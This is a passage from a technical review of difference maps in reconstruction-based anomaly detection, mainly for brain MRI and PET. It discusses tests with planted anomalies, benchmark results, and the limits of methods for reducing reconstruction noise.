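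A difference map is most like an attribution map when the detector's score is the sum of the absolute differences. The map's values then add up exactly to the score, much as completeness requires of an attribution method. But changing one pixel also changes the code, and therefore the reconstruction everywhere else. Repairing the pixel with the largest difference could lower the score by much more or much less than that difference.

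Counterfactual editing is the only one of the three constructions that depends on a separate classifier. When Cohen and colleagues scrambled their classifier layer by layer, their maps changed faster than those from the gradient, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients. They also avoid most of the reconstruction noise by comparing the edited image with the unedited reconstruction instead of the original X-ray. Subtracting the edited image from the original would give

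$$x - D(z_\lambda) = \underbrace{x - D(z)}_{\text{reconstruction residual}} + \underbrace{D(z) - D(z_\lambda)}_{\text{effect of the edit}}$$

and the first term would appear in the map even if the edit had changed nothing. Cohen and colleagues keep only the second term, and take its largest absolute value at each pixel over a range of $\lambda$.

The drawback is that the map now explains the classifier's response to the reconstruction, which may differ from its response to the original. If the classifier relies on a small hospital tag that the decoder has blurred away, no edit can reveal that reliance. Cohen and colleagues warn that a decoder that isn't expressive enough cannot represent the features the classifier used. They found that a very short code lost small structures such as the ribs, while a long one produced spotty changes that didn't clearly alter the disease.

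The edit may also change things that the classifier ignores. A decoder trained on real X-rays may alter the lungs whenever it shrinks the heart, because the two vary together in patients. The map will then mark both. *CoLa-DCE* (2024) points out that when an edit made with a diffusion model changes many features slightly, a person comparing the two pictures can't tell which changes affected the prediction.

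## Planted anomalies as a test of difference maps

Because a patient's scan has no healthy version to compare it with, researchers often test difference maps on healthy people's scans that they have altered themselves. They then have the original scan and know which pixels they changed and by how much. Unlike in the classifier tests that plant a watermark and reassign the labels, the decoder is trained on unaltered images, and the anomaly appears only in the test scans.

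### Discs in healthy brain scans

Meissen and colleagues used 800 MRI scans of healthy young adults, 60% for training and 40% for testing. They took 20 slices from around the centre of each training scan and the central slice of each test scan. Brightness ranged from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.446 outside the background. In every test slice, they altered a disc of radius 20 pixels at a random place inside the brain, then scored the difference map by its average precision. The disc covers about 1,260 of the 65,536 pixels in a slice, so a map of random numbers would score about 0.02.

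They first filled the disc with a single brightness and used a blurred copy of the healthy slice as the reconstruction, in place of a decoder's output. This imitates a decoder that removes the anomaly perfectly and whose only fault is blur. Even slight blur greatly reduced average precision for discs with brightness between about 0.2 and 0.6, while brighter discs remained easy to find.

The blind spot arises because most brain tissue has a brightness in that range. A disc with a brightness of 0.5 over tissue of 0.45 leaves a difference of only 0.05. The blur from the earlier six-pixel example produces an error of almost 0.09 wherever tissue of 0.45 borders on a structure of 0.1, so every pixel along such an edge outranks the disc. A disc with a brightness of 0.9 leaves a difference of 0.45 and outranks the edges. To check this explanation, Meissen and colleagues repeated the experiment after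 spreading the brain's brightness values evenly over the whole range, and the loss of precision spread symmetrically over that range too. The blind spot therefore depends on which brightness values are common in healthy tissue.

The next experiment changed the texture of the disc but hardly its average brightness. The researchers pushed the pixels outwards from the centre, pulled them inwards, or shuffled them at random. Shuffling destroys all the anatomy inside the disc, yet the average precision was about the same as for a uniform disc of 0.44. Discs with pixels pushed outwards or pulled inwards were even harder to find. Meissen and colleagues conclude that texture is irrelevant to this kind of map, because it compares each pixel only with its own reconstruction. A distortion mostly replaces a pixel with a similar one from nearby, so the differences are small even if the pattern looks wrong.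 The conclusion applies to the raw map, and a method that compares whole patches could still detect a change in texture.

Finally, they trained real decoders, including plain autoencoders with latent codes of different lengths and a VQ-VAE, which stores an image as a grid of entries from a learned codebook and reproduces fine detail well. At first they gave the decoders the healthy slice and subtracted its reconstruction from the slice with the disc. The results looked much like those with artificial blur, with a trough at a brightness of about 0.4. The VQ-VAE performed like a blur with a standard deviation of 0.61 pixels. The plain autoencoders performed like a blur of 5 pixels, but that was the strongest blur tested, so their best match could be stronger still. Among the plain autoencoders, those with longer codes did slightly better because their reconstructions were more accurate.

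When the decoders received the slice with the disc in it, as they would in practice, this order reversed. The plain autoencoders with longer codes did worse, and the VQ-VAE's performance dropped the most because it reproduced the disc along with the brain. In one example, an autoencoder with a code of 128 numbers produced a slightly enlarged ventricle, one of the brain's fluid-filled cavities, apparently in response to the disc.

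Testing a decoder only on the clean slice can lead to choosing the wrong decoder. Artificial blur can still be used to predict, with little computation, which anomalies reconstruction noise will hide. But it can't be used to choose between models, because a blurred healthy slice never contains any of the anomaly.

A uniform disc with a sharp border is a crude stand-in for a lesion, and Meissen and colleagues note that their anomalies don't cover cases such as an organ of abnormal size. The blind spot probably still matters for real lesions. In four collections of brain scans that researchers often use to test these methods, the lesions tend to be brighter than normal tissue, so good results there are weak evidence that a method can detect lesions of ordinary brightness.

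### Dimmed regions in PET scans

Dementia changes a scan more faintly and over a wider area than a disc does. Hassanaly, Brianceau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of pseudo-healthy image reconstruction for anomaly detection with deep generative models*, studied FDG PET, a scan that shows how much glucose each part of the brain takes up. Alzheimer's disease reduces uptake in regions including the parietal and temporal lobes. Datasets of these patients have no outlines of the affected tissue to compare a difference map against.

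The researchers trained a three-dimensional VAE with a code of 256 numbers on more than 500 scans of healthy people. In scans of 60 other healthy people, they lowered the signal in regions associated with Alzheimer's disease by 5 to 70% and softened the regions' borders to make the change look more natural. They also made five sets of scans imitating other forms of dementia, with the signal lowered by 30%.

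Each pair provides four images: the healthy scan $x$, the altered scan $x'$, and their reconstructions $\hat x$ and $\hat x'$. With all four, the difference map of the altered scan splits into three parts:

$$x' - \hat x' = \underbrace{(x' - x)}_{\text{planted change}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat x)}_{\text{ordinary noise}} + \underbrace{(\hat x - \hat x')}_{\text{decoder's response to the anomaly}}$$

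For a real patient, only the left side is known. Suppose the uptake at some point is 1.00 in the healthy scan and 0.70 after the dimming, and the decoder outputs 0.95 for the healthy scan and 0.90 for the altered one. The map shows 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20, although the planted change is −0.30. Of the missing 0.10, 0.05 is the decoder's error on the healthy scan, and the other 0.05 is the part of the anomaly that the decoder reproduces. With a patient's scan, nobody could distinguish a loss of 0.30 that the map understates from a loss of 0.20 that it shows in full.

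Hassanaly and colleagues didn't calculate this split point by point, but they compared the same images. They measured how far the reconstruction of the altered scan was from the altered scan itself and from the healthy original. Only the second measurement requires both scans. For dimming of less than 20%, the two errors were about the same, so the reconstruction noise hid the anomaly. From 20% upwards, the difference was statistically significant. They conclude that the residual can reveal a loss of about 25%, which is the average loss an earlier study found in a relevant region in Alzheimer's patients.

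That threshold should be treated as approximate. As the study describes it, the significance test used the error against the healthy original, which a clinic would not have. On the other hand, the error is averaged over the whole brain, most of which the researchers had not altered, so a more local comparison might find more. When they compared average uptake in 23 regions instead, the scans with 30% dimming differed significantly from their reconstructions in the areas associated with the simulated disease (the parietal and temporal lobes, the hippocampus and the amygdala), but not in most other regions.

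The dimming percentages also overstate the change in uptake. The study defines a healthiness score as the average uptake in the dimmed region divided by the average in the rest of the brain. The score ranged from 0.99 to 1.08 for the healthy scans and from 0.82 to 0.91 after 30% dimming. The midpoint of the range fell by only about a sixth, presumably because the softened borders weaken the effect inside the region and spread some of it outside. A simulated loss of 25% may therefore be milder than an average loss of 25% in a patient. Even so, the overall reconstruction errors of 353 real Alzheimer's patients overlapped too much with those of healthy people to separate the two groups.

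The pairs also show that the decoder filled in most of the uptake missing from the altered scans, as it should. For the simulated Alzheimer's disease, the reconstructions of the healthy and altered scans had an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.988, and for the other dementias it was between 0.992 and 0.9995. The reconstructions of the healthy scans had an SSIM of only 0.878 with the scans themselves. After 30% dimming, the healthiness score of the reconstructions was between 0.95 and 1.03, close to that of the originals.

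"Nearly identical" slightly overstates the similarity, though. With 30% dimming, the mean squared error against the healthy original was 0.00223, 23% higher than the 0.00182 when the decoder was given the healthy scan. Identical reconstructions would have had the same error. SSIM is also a lenient measure here, since the alteration leaves most of the brain untouched. A decoder that produced the same average brain for everybody would score a perfect 1. Hassanaly and colleagues have some evidence against that possibility, because scans of the same person from different visits had much more similar codes than scans of different people.

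They also attribute the similarity to the encoder, which they say assigns almost the same code to both versions of a scan. Their evidence is a plot of the two main directions of variation among healthy codes. Senellart and colleagues, who used the same kind of simulation with related models, compared the full codes and found that those of altered scans were at least ten times as far from those of healthy scans as two healthy groups were from each other. In training runs where this distance was larger, the reconstructions were also further from healthy. The comparison of full codes is better evidence, even though the models differed, because a two-dimensional plot can easily miss a shift in the other dimensions.

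The severity chosen for a planted anomaly affects the score more than the choice of model does. When Senellart and colleagues increased the dimming from 30% to 50%, the average precision of their seven models rose from 48–56% to 79–85%. Scores also varied with the random starting point for training. Across 30 training runs of one model, the standard deviation of its average precision was 3.3 points, a substantial fraction of the eight-point gap between the best and worst models at 30%.

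Hassanaly and colleagues see their pairs as a way to screen models before asking clinicians to judge the images. They acknowledge that the simulated disease is symmetrical and uniform, unlike much real dementia, and that smaller anomalies would be a harder test. The percentage of dimming also has no known relation to a patient's memory or other symptoms.

### Squares and stripes on handwritten characters

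The experiments with brain scans measured how well difference maps find an anomaly. In *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues (2024) instead planted anomalies to illustrate a new kind of map. The map belongs to a detector for images unlike those the network was trained on.

The network is a spiking neural network, so its units communicate through discrete pulses, somewhat like neurons in a brain. Most methods for making attribution maps need gradients, which such pulses don't provide directly. The network is trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm, which gives each layer its own objective of responding strongly to an image with the correct label attached and weakly to one with a wrong label. Images of the same class then produce similar patterns of activity. The detector stores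 many of these patterns and treats a new image as unfamiliar if the patterns it produces are far from all the stored ones.

To make a map, the user picks a class $c$, for instance the digit 3. The software starts from the network's code for the image $x$ and adjusts this code, $\ell$, by gradient descent to reduce

$$L(\ell) = \lVert D(\ell) - x \rVert_2 + \alpha \min_{m \in \mathcal{L}_c} d(\ell, m)$$

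where $D$ is a decoder that turns codes back into images and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the set of stored codes for genuine 3s. The first term keeps the drawing close to the image, and the second pulls the code towards the nearest genuine 3. When the search settles, the map is $x - D(\ell)$. Red marks something in the image that the drawing lacks, and blue marks something that is missing from the image. The search resembles the restoration method of Schlegl and colleagues, with stored codes in place of a discriminator.

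The weight $\alpha$ can determine whether an anomaly appears in the map. Suppose someone has added a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to a black corner. A drawing without the square is at a distance of at least $\sqrt{25} = 5$ from the image. Suppose also that one candidate code keeps the square and has a distance of 1 from the image and 3 from the nearest stored code. Another removes the square and has distances of 5 and 1. If $\alpha = 1$, the losses are 4 and 6, so the search keeps the square and the map is blank there. If $\alpha = 3$, the losses are 10 and 8, so the search removes the square and the map shows it in red.

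Terres-Escudero and colleagues tried the method on MNIST digits and on KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format of 28 by 28 pixels. They altered the images in four ways:

- a 5 by 5 square, two pixels from the borders of a randomly chosen corner
- an added stripe, three pixels wide, running across or down the middle
- an erased stripe of the same width
- Gaussian noise over the whole image

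They show eight maps, one for each alteration in each collection. On the digits, the square and the added stripe appear in red and the erased stripe in blue, and the noisy digit has a clean reconstruction. Every digit map also shows distortions along the digit's borders, most of all in the example with the added stripe. The KMNIST maps are noisier, and one reconstruction has blurred outlines and is missing an upper stroke. The networks were also less accurate on these characters, recognising 71% or 86% of them depending on the version, compared with 93% of the digits. The researchers judge that the artifacts are still easy to tell from the noisy contours, and conclude that the method produces interpretable maps.

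The maps are weaker evidence than they look. The distorted borders are what one would expect from reconstruction noise, because a digit consists largely of sharp edges between black and white. The study doesn't include a map of the same digit without the artifact, which would show how much of the border signal is there anyway. The researchers also picked images at random, then kept those whose results most clearly showed what the maps could do. They adjusted $\alpha$ by hand in each experiment to get the best map, and they report no score for how well any map matches its artifact.

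The eight maps therefore show that the method can mark an artifact when the person tuning the settings knows where it is. They don't show how often it would do so for a user who had to choose $\alpha$ without that knowledge. Some of the tasks are also easy. Digits rarely reach the corners, so subtracting the average digit would probably reveal the square too. The erased stripe is harder, because the decoder has to supply the missing strokes. Noise that covers the whole image can't test localisation.

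### Controls for the digit experiment

Maps of unaltered digits, made with the same $\alpha$, would be the most useful addition. Since each altered image has a clean original, researchers could subtract the original's map from the altered version's map. Shared distortions would cancel, leaving the part of the map that the artifact causes. If the borders stayed bright after this subtraction, the artifact would be disturbing how the decoder draws the rest of the digit.

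To find out how often the method works, the researchers would have to fix $\alpha$ using one set of images and report results for every image in another. Average precision would be a suitable score, as in the experiment with the discs. A random map would score about 3.2% for the square and 10.7% for a stripe, the share of the image each covers. The target should include only pixels whose value changed, because erasing a stripe has no effect where the image was already black, and a map that left those pixels blank would be correct.

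Even a perfect score for the map would not show that the detector relied on the artifact, because the detector compares codes with stored codes and doesn't use the decoder. Erasing the highlighted pixels and checking whether the detector's score falls would test this. Removal tests usually lack a good fill value, but here the original digit supplies one. The tester could restore the original values of the highest-ranked pixels, a few at a time, and compare the fall in the detector's score with the fall from restoring pixels in random order. A map that ranked border pixels highest would do badly, because restoring a pixel that never changed has no effect. To learn whether the border distortions matter to the detector, the tester could replace the border pixels with the decoder's version. If the detector's score barely changed, the distortions would be noise to the detector.

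This detector uses two scoring formulas, which complicates the test. It normally scores an image by its distance $s$ from the stored codes, but when the network hardly responds to the image, it uses $\gamma - s$, where $\gamma$ is 10,000 or 1,000,000. Restoring a single pixel could switch an image from one formula to the other and change its score enormously. Reporting $s$ itself, together with the share of images that the detector stops flagging as unfamiliar, would be safer.

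A comparison with an ordinary autoencoder would also help. If the autoencoder's difference maps marked the squares and stripes equally well, the spiking network's special training would have contributed little to its own maps.

### From planted anomalies to clinical ones

Even with good controls, a planted anomaly may be easier or harder to find than a real one. One way to check is to compare how a doctor reads both. *LesionStudio* (2026) describes a platform that inserts artificial lesions into PET and similar scans. A physician who read the scans found 26 of 30 inserted lesions and 29 real ones. The physician's confidence ratings separated the two kinds no better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.49 (0.5 is chance). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.64, so a modest ability to tell them apart remains possible. A decoder might also react to traces of the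 insertion that no person would notice.

Inserted lesions can measure contrast as well as location. *Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly* (Tricard, Brandstätter and colleagues, 2026) uses them to measure how much of a lesion's contrast survives when a generative model reconstructs a scan from incomplete measurements. Hospitals may take fewer measurements to save time or reduce radiation, and a model trained mostly on normal images then tends to pull unusual values back towards normal. In the simplest case, the share of the contrast that survives is $r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the normal variation between images divided by the variance of the measurement noise. Half of the contrast survives when $r = 1$, and 90% survives when $r = 9$.

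The experiments by Tricard and colleagues also show that a planted test can leave out a source of error. The difference between a reconstructed scan and a healthy reference contains the lesion, the error in the reconstruction and the error in the reference. For chest CT scans with twelve types of inserted lesion, the reference was the original image without the lesion, so it had no error. For brain MRI with real tumours, they had to estimate the reference by having a model fill in alternate squares of the image with healthy tissue. Their method, which protects the reliably measured parts of the image from the model, helped there too, raising the share of tumours found from 38.8% to 47.5% at a rate of one false mark per four slices. But a perfect reference removes the noise that affects most difference maps, so success with one doesn't show how well a decoder will do when it has to guess the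 healthy anatomy.

Similar scores on planted and clinical anomalies can also be misleading. In *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies*, Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on normal pelvic MRI scans to catch unsuitable images before radiotherapy. The AUC was 0.97 for synthetic anomalies and 0.95 for clinical ones. These scores don't necessarily show that the synthetic test predicts clinical performance, because the two sets contained different kinds of anomalies. The 242 synthetic anomalies were faults that affect the whole image, such as noise, blur and motion. The 36 clinical ones included hip implants, applicators for internal radiotherapy and scans with a cropped field of view. In at least 22 of the 36, the scan settings also differed from those of the training images, which could have been enough for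 the detector to flag them.

The detector missed all five patients with a hydrogel spacer, a soft implant that separates the prostate from the rectum. None of the synthetic anomalies resembled a spacer. (Five misses among 36 cases would limit the sensitivity to 86%, so the reported 90.9% must come from a different count or threshold.) A second version of the detector had an AUC of 0.81 on brain scans with abnormalities marked by a radiologist. All these figures are for whole images or slices. Kadhim and colleagues judged the heatmaps only by eye and didn't measure whether they mark the right place for either kind of anomaly.

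*A Principled Approach to Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Myles, Baugh and colleagues, 2026) did measure location on both. Its method treats an abnormal image as an altered healthy image and estimates the alteration's location, size and strength. For handwritten digits with a planted swelling, the estimated centre was off by an average of 0.87 pixels. The same formula generated the swellings in the training and test images, so this is close to a best case. A separate set of digits had breaks in their strokes, which the formula can't produce. The method could not describe these breaks, but it still detected most of them because it also checks whether the repaired image looks healthy. Without that check, the AUC for broken digits fell from 92.3% to 61.0%.

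For brain scans, they trained the method on patches of foreign texture in healthy brains and tested it on real strokes and tumours.

| Real lesions | Rank correlation for size | Rank correlation for brightness | Centre within 4 pixels of the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes, T1-weighted MRI | 0.60 | 0.32 | 29% |
| Tumours, T1-weighted MRI | 0.56 | 0.12 | 54% |
| Tumours, T2-weighted MRI | 0.74 | 0.49 | 72% |

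Size estimates carried over fairly well, but location estimates were much worse than on the digits. For strokes, Myles and colleagues attribute this to the many small lesions. The test also used only slices that contained a lesion, so it doesn't count false alarms on healthy ones. Brightness estimates were poorest for tumours on T1-weighted scans, where tumours often differ little in brightness from the tissue around them. In the experiment by Meissen and colleagues, discs with similarly low contrast were also the hardest to find, so in this respect the results on the crudest planted anomalies were a fair guide to results on real ones.

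## Difference maps on real images and attempts to reduce the noise

Real scans lack the exact ground truth that planted anomalies provide. For patients, researchers rely on lesions that experts have outlined by hand, and for healthy people they assume that a correct map is empty. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers applied both checks to eight methods for brain MRI in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025).

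They trained each method separately on T1-weighted and T2-weighted scans, two kinds of MRI that show the same tissue at different brightness. Each training set had about 2,970 scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89, taken on six scanners. The test sets, with 2,221 T1 scans and 1,262 T2 scans, included healthy people and patients with tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis (MS) or white matter hyperintensities, small bright spots that become common with age.

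Four of the methods (Disyre, ANDi, IterMask and RIAD) predict a healthy-looking image and compare it with the scan. The other four (FAE, UniAD, RD and PatchCore) compare features, meaning the internal activations of a network trained on ordinary photographs. The Dice score measures how well the marked region $A$ matches the expert's outline $B$:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

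The overlap score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Scores range from about 0.03 to 0.65 in the study's summary, though a few of the detailed results for MS are as low as 0.015. Disyre scored highest, on tumours in T2 scans. The table shows some of the results for T1 scans. False alarms are the average share of healthy voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that a method marked.

| Method | Compares | Dice, tumours | Dice, MS | False alarms, familiar scanner | False alarms, 1.5-tesla scanners |
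|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disyre | images | 0.264 | 0.139 | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| ANDi | images | 0.232 | 0.125 | 0.38% | 0.48% |
| IterMask | images | 0.297 | 0.031 | 1.71% | 16.0% |
| RIAD | images | 0.161 | 0.045 | 8.30% | 12.3% |
| FAE | features | 0.437 | 0.015 | 0.22% | 1.44% |
| PatchCore | features | 0.321 | 0.025 | 0.03% | 1.84% |
| UniAD | features | 0.239 | 0.048 | 0.66% | 1.12% |
| RD | features | 0.231 | 0.026 | 1.29% | 7.95% |

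No method was best at everything. FAE did best on these tumours but worst on the MS lesions, which are much smaller.

### Why a threshold tuned on the test set flatters a method

A difference map has a number for every voxel, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a voxel counts as abnormal. Researchers usually try many thresholds on the test scans and report the highest Dice score, which a clinic could do only if it already knew the diagnosis. The chosen threshold fits chance features of those scans. It also fits the size and brightness of one kind of lesion, because most test sets contain only one kind.

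Frotscher and colleagues calculated this score too, but they also tested each method with one fixed threshold, chosen on 92 separate scans covering all the lesion types. For MS lesions in T2 scans, PatchCore's Dice score fell from 0.058 with the test-tuned threshold to 0.015 with the fixed one. FAE's fell only from 0.048 to 0.031, so it then scored higher than PatchCore. For large lesions, the choice of threshold often made little difference. Disyre's score for tumours in T2 scans was 0.646 with one threshold and 0.645 with the other.

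Even the fixed threshold gives somewhat optimistic results. The 92 scans came from the same collections as the patients' test scans, and the researchers also used them to decide when to stop training. A hospital looking for an unforeseen disease would have no such scans.

### False alarms that depend on the person and the scanner

At a fixed threshold, PatchCore marked 0.03% of healthy voxels as abnormal on a scanner like those in the training data and 1.84% on older 1.5-tesla scanners. Frotscher and colleagues attribute the poor results on the older scanners to lower image quality and the small number of such scans in the training data.

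In a separate group of 725 healthy volunteers, all eight methods marked more voxels in older people than in younger ones, and more in men than in women. On T1 scans, FAE marked 1.05% of voxels in men and 0.60% in women. The researchers think the age effect comes from normal brain ageing. The choice of training scans may contribute, because 1,739 of the roughly 2,970 came from two projects on children, adolescents and young adults. Some of the marks may also be correct, because an old brain can have minor damage without any illness. The assumption that the correct map for a healthy person is empty is therefore only approximate.

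Collecting more healthy scans would probably not solve the problem. When the researchers retrained most of the methods on only 3% of the data, Dice scores and false alarms on a familiar scanner hardly changed, except for UniAD's results and IterMask's false alarms.

### Thresholding the raw scan

A method with no training can beat learned models. In *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI* (2021), Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert, who also worked on the disc experiments, tested one on FLAIR scans, a type of MRI that suppresses the signal from fluid. Tumours and MS lesions usually look brighter than other tissue on these scans. The method spreads each scan's brightness values evenly over the available range, marks everything above a threshold and deletes clumps of fewer than 20 voxels.

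On two collections of MS scans, this gave Dice scores of 0.374 and 0.431, compared with 0.333 and 0.342 for the best learned models in an earlier comparison. It also scored higher than a more elaborate transformer model on MS lesions (0.613 against 0.465 on four central slices), but slightly lower on tumours (0.738 against 0.759).

Meissen and colleagues noticed that the best autoencoders in the earlier comparison produced reconstructions with almost no texture. Subtracting such a reconstruction from a scan mostly gives back the scan, so the lesion stands out because it was already bright. They suspect that the subtraction made the result worse than using the scan alone, which is the effect reconstruction noise would have.

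The comparison is limited because the researchers took the competitors' scores from publications instead of running the models again, and calculated their own scores with the threshold that worked best on the test data. Their method also depends on knowing in advance that the lesions are bright, so it would never find a shrunken region or a dark lesion.

Later work has partly overturned the 2021 result. *Patched Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2023) tested thresholding on T2 scans, where healthy fluid is also bright. On tumours, thresholding came last with a Dice score of 0.197, while the learned models scored between 0.242 and 0.490. On MS lesions it scored 0.062, ahead of three of the six established learned methods, and the best new model reached only 0.105. Frotscher and colleagues didn't include thresholding among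 their eight methods and didn't use FLAIR scans. Learned models therefore clearly outperform thresholding on tumours in T2 scans, but neither study contradicts the 2021 finding for MS lesions in FLAIR scans. A new method tested on bright lesions in FLAIR should still have to beat thresholding.

### Retinal scans and authentic photographs

Difference maps have similar trouble outside brain imaging. *Anatomy-Aware Unsupervised Detection and Localization of Retinal Abnormalities in Optical Coherence Tomography* (Haghighi, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) used 48,286 normal cross-sections of the retina as training data. The researchers distorted some of the images by bending the retinal layers or adding dark patches, and trained the decoder to return the originals. Their maps combine the pixel difference with a structural similarity (SSIM) term.

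The maps had a Dice score of 0.200 on a separate collection of scans from three makes of scanner, in which experts had outlined pockets of fluid. The other models scored at most 0.185. If the marked and true regions are the same size, a score of 0.2 means that a fifth of each overlaps the other. The model was much better at telling diseased scans from healthy ones. On another external collection, a diseased scan had a higher anomaly score than a healthy one 88% of the time. Even when the anomaly score is reliable, then, the map may not show what caused it.

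*MIRROR* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, claims nearly noise-free maps for authentic photographs, which it says yield "negligible residuals". The detector turns an image into features, rebuilds them from a bank of 4,096 patterns learned from 200,000 real photographs, and subtracts the result. Its heatmaps therefore show differences in features, not pixels. In the examples, the heatmaps of authentic photographs are almost uniformly dark, while those of generated images have bright patches.

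These examples are the only direct evidence for the claim. The study doesn't report how large the residuals are over a set of held-out photographs or how often an authentic one has a bright patch. Detection accuracy averages 94.0% over six standard benchmarks, but that doesn't show that real photographs have small residuals. A classifier trained on both real and generated images interprets the residuals, and it could succeed even if those of real photographs were large, as long as their pattern differed from that of generated ones. An experiment in the same study supports this. When Liu and colleagues filled the bank with patterns from generated images only, which should fit authentic photographs less well, average accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 86.6%.

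### Filtering and trimming the map

The simplest correction is to filter the finished map. A median filter replaces each value with the median of the values around it. Reconstruction noise often forms thin sheets along the boundaries between tissues. A sheet one voxel thick fills 9 of the 27 voxels in a cube three voxels wide, so the median comes from the background and the sheet disappears. The filter also removes a lesion of 2 by 2 by 2 voxels, because it fills at most 8 of the 27.

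Frotscher and colleagues report benchmark results with and without a filter four voxels wide. The filter helped ANDi most, reducing false alarms on the 1.5-tesla scans from 3.71% to 0.48% and raising the Dice score for tumours in T2 scans from 0.358 to 0.425. IterMask's false alarms on the same 1.5-tesla scans fell only from 16.7% to 16.0%, presumably because the false alarms formed solid blobs.

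For MS lesions in T2 scans, the filter lowered Disyre's Dice score from 0.197 to 0.172. The main cause seems to be the threshold, which the researchers had chosen on the unfiltered maps, rather than the loss of small lesions. With the best threshold for each version of the map, the score fell only from 0.208 to 0.205. Anyone who adds a filter should therefore choose the threshold again afterwards.

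Mask erosion discards the outermost layers of the brain, where residuals are often large. Behrendt and colleagues removed three layers of voxels after halving the resolution of the scans. If the voxels were then about 2 mm wide, the discarded rim was about 6 mm thick, which would be almost a quarter of the volume of a brain-sized sphere. Erosion removes the false alarms in the rim but also makes it impossible to detect lesions there, and a score calculated only on the remaining tissue would not count those missed lesions.

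### Dividing by the expected error

A residual of 0.2 is unremarkable at an edge that the decoder always blurs, but it is suspicious in smooth tissue. One correction therefore divides each residual by the error $\sigma_i$ that is normal for that place:

$$s_i = \frac{|x_i - \hat x_i|}{\sigma_i}$$

*MedIAnomaly* describes a 2020 version by Mao and colleagues in which the autoencoder also estimates the uncertainty of its reconstruction at each pixel. In the earlier row of six pixels, the two healthy pixels at the edge had residuals of 0.25 and the abnormal one had 0.2. If the expected error is 0.25 at the edge and 0.05 elsewhere, dividing each residual by its expected error gives scores of 1, 1 and 4, so the abnormal pixel ranks first instead of third.

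Dividing by the expected error makes the map less sensitive at edges. A lesion there with a residual of 0.45 would score 1.8, while a faint speck in smooth tissue with a residual of only 0.1 would score 2. The network may also predict a high error for a lesion because its texture is unfamiliar, and the division would then hide the lesion.

The expected error can also be far too small. In the work on incomplete measurements described in the previous section, Tricard and colleagues drew 16 reconstructions of each scan and used their spread to measure uncertainty. Their 90% intervals for reliably measured image components contained the true value only 68% of the time on average across eight generative models, and 32% of the time for the worst model. When the reconstructions agree too closely, small errors in healthy tissue look significant.

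Multiplying every score by a single factor, fitted on healthy images, corrects part of this. For CT models that did not check their output against the measurements, it lowered the median false alarm rate from 40% to 6%. But sensitivity at a matched false alarm rate of 5% stayed at 34%, because a single factor can't change which places rank highest. Changing the ranking requires a correction that varies by place or by scan.

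*MedIAnomaly* also mentions methods that warp the reconstruction to line up with the scan before the subtraction. This should help when an edge in the reconstruction is sharp but slightly out of place. But a flexible warp might also stretch a normal ventricle to match an enlarged one, which would remove a sign of disease from the map.

### Subtracting two decoder outputs

The latent shift method of Cohen and colleagues subtracts one decoder output from another, so errors that both outputs share cancel. The same idea could be used to find anomalies, by subtracting a healthy-looking output from an ordinary reconstruction. Suppose that the ordinary reconstruction contains a share $c$ of the anomaly $a$ and an error $e$, while the healthy-looking one contains no anomaly and an error $e'$:

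$$(h + c\,a + e) - (h + e') = c\,a + (e - e')$$

If the two errors are equal, the noise is gone. But the anomaly now has a strength of $c\,a$, whereas an ordinary difference map shows $(1-c)\,a$. Decoders that remove the anomaly completely ($c = 0$) are best for ordinary difference maps, but they would leave this map blank.

Hassanaly and colleagues' simulated PET scans give an idea of both effects. The decoder's outputs for the healthy and dimmed versions of a scan were much more alike than a healthy scan and its reconstruction, so most of the reconstruction error would cancel. But the decoder had also filled in most of the dimmed region, so most of the anomaly would cancel. The method suits counterfactual edits better, because they are meant to show what moves a classifier's output, and the decoder can learn from images of sick people as well as healthy ones.

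### Denoising and diffusion models

Better decoders reduce the noise in the reconstruction itself. A denoising autoencoder learns to remove artificial noise from healthy scans, in the hope that it will also remove lesions. In the comparison by Behrendt and colleagues, its average error on held-out healthy scans was 0.010, against 0.031 for the plain autoencoder. It also had a higher Dice score for tumours, at 0.371 against 0.329. For MS lesions, its Dice score was the lowest of all the methods, at 0.036 against 0.071 for the plain autoencoder.

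Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2023) found in *Generalizing Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that a denoising autoencoder repaired structures resembling its training noise and missed others. It detected only 31% of the cases of enlarged ventricles, which look nothing like added noise.

A diffusion model also removes noise, but it learns to do so at many noise levels. Behrendt and colleagues tried to preserve more healthy detail by adding noise to one patch of a slice at a time, so that the model could use the intact surroundings to redraw it, and then joining the redrawn patches. This reduced the error on healthy scans from 0.013 with an ordinary diffusion model to 0.011, and raised the Dice score for tumours from 0.407 to 0.490. With the standard patch size, each slice needs four passes through the model instead of one. The user also has to choose a noise level; results were best at step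 400 of 1,000 and worse at lower and higher steps.

Disyre, the strongest method in the benchmark by Frotscher and colleagues, replaces the noise with artificial lesions of varied shape, texture and brightness, and learns to undo them. Part of its success comes from how it prepares the training images, which includes stretching them and changing their brightness. Performance dropped when the researchers left this step out. Disyre also remains sensitive to the scanner, as its Dice score for strokes fell from 0.432 on familiar scanners to 0.384 on unfamiliar ones, most clearly for large lesions.

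### Comparing features or patches

Comparing single pixels heavily penalises a reconstruction for a slightly misplaced edge. Features summarise a small area, so they change less when an edge moves by a pixel and more when the texture is wrong. Bercea and colleagues multiplied the pixel difference by two maps of the difference in features, so that a spot had to differ in both pixels and features to score highly. They first adjusted the contrast of both images, because raw residuals depend heavily on brightness.

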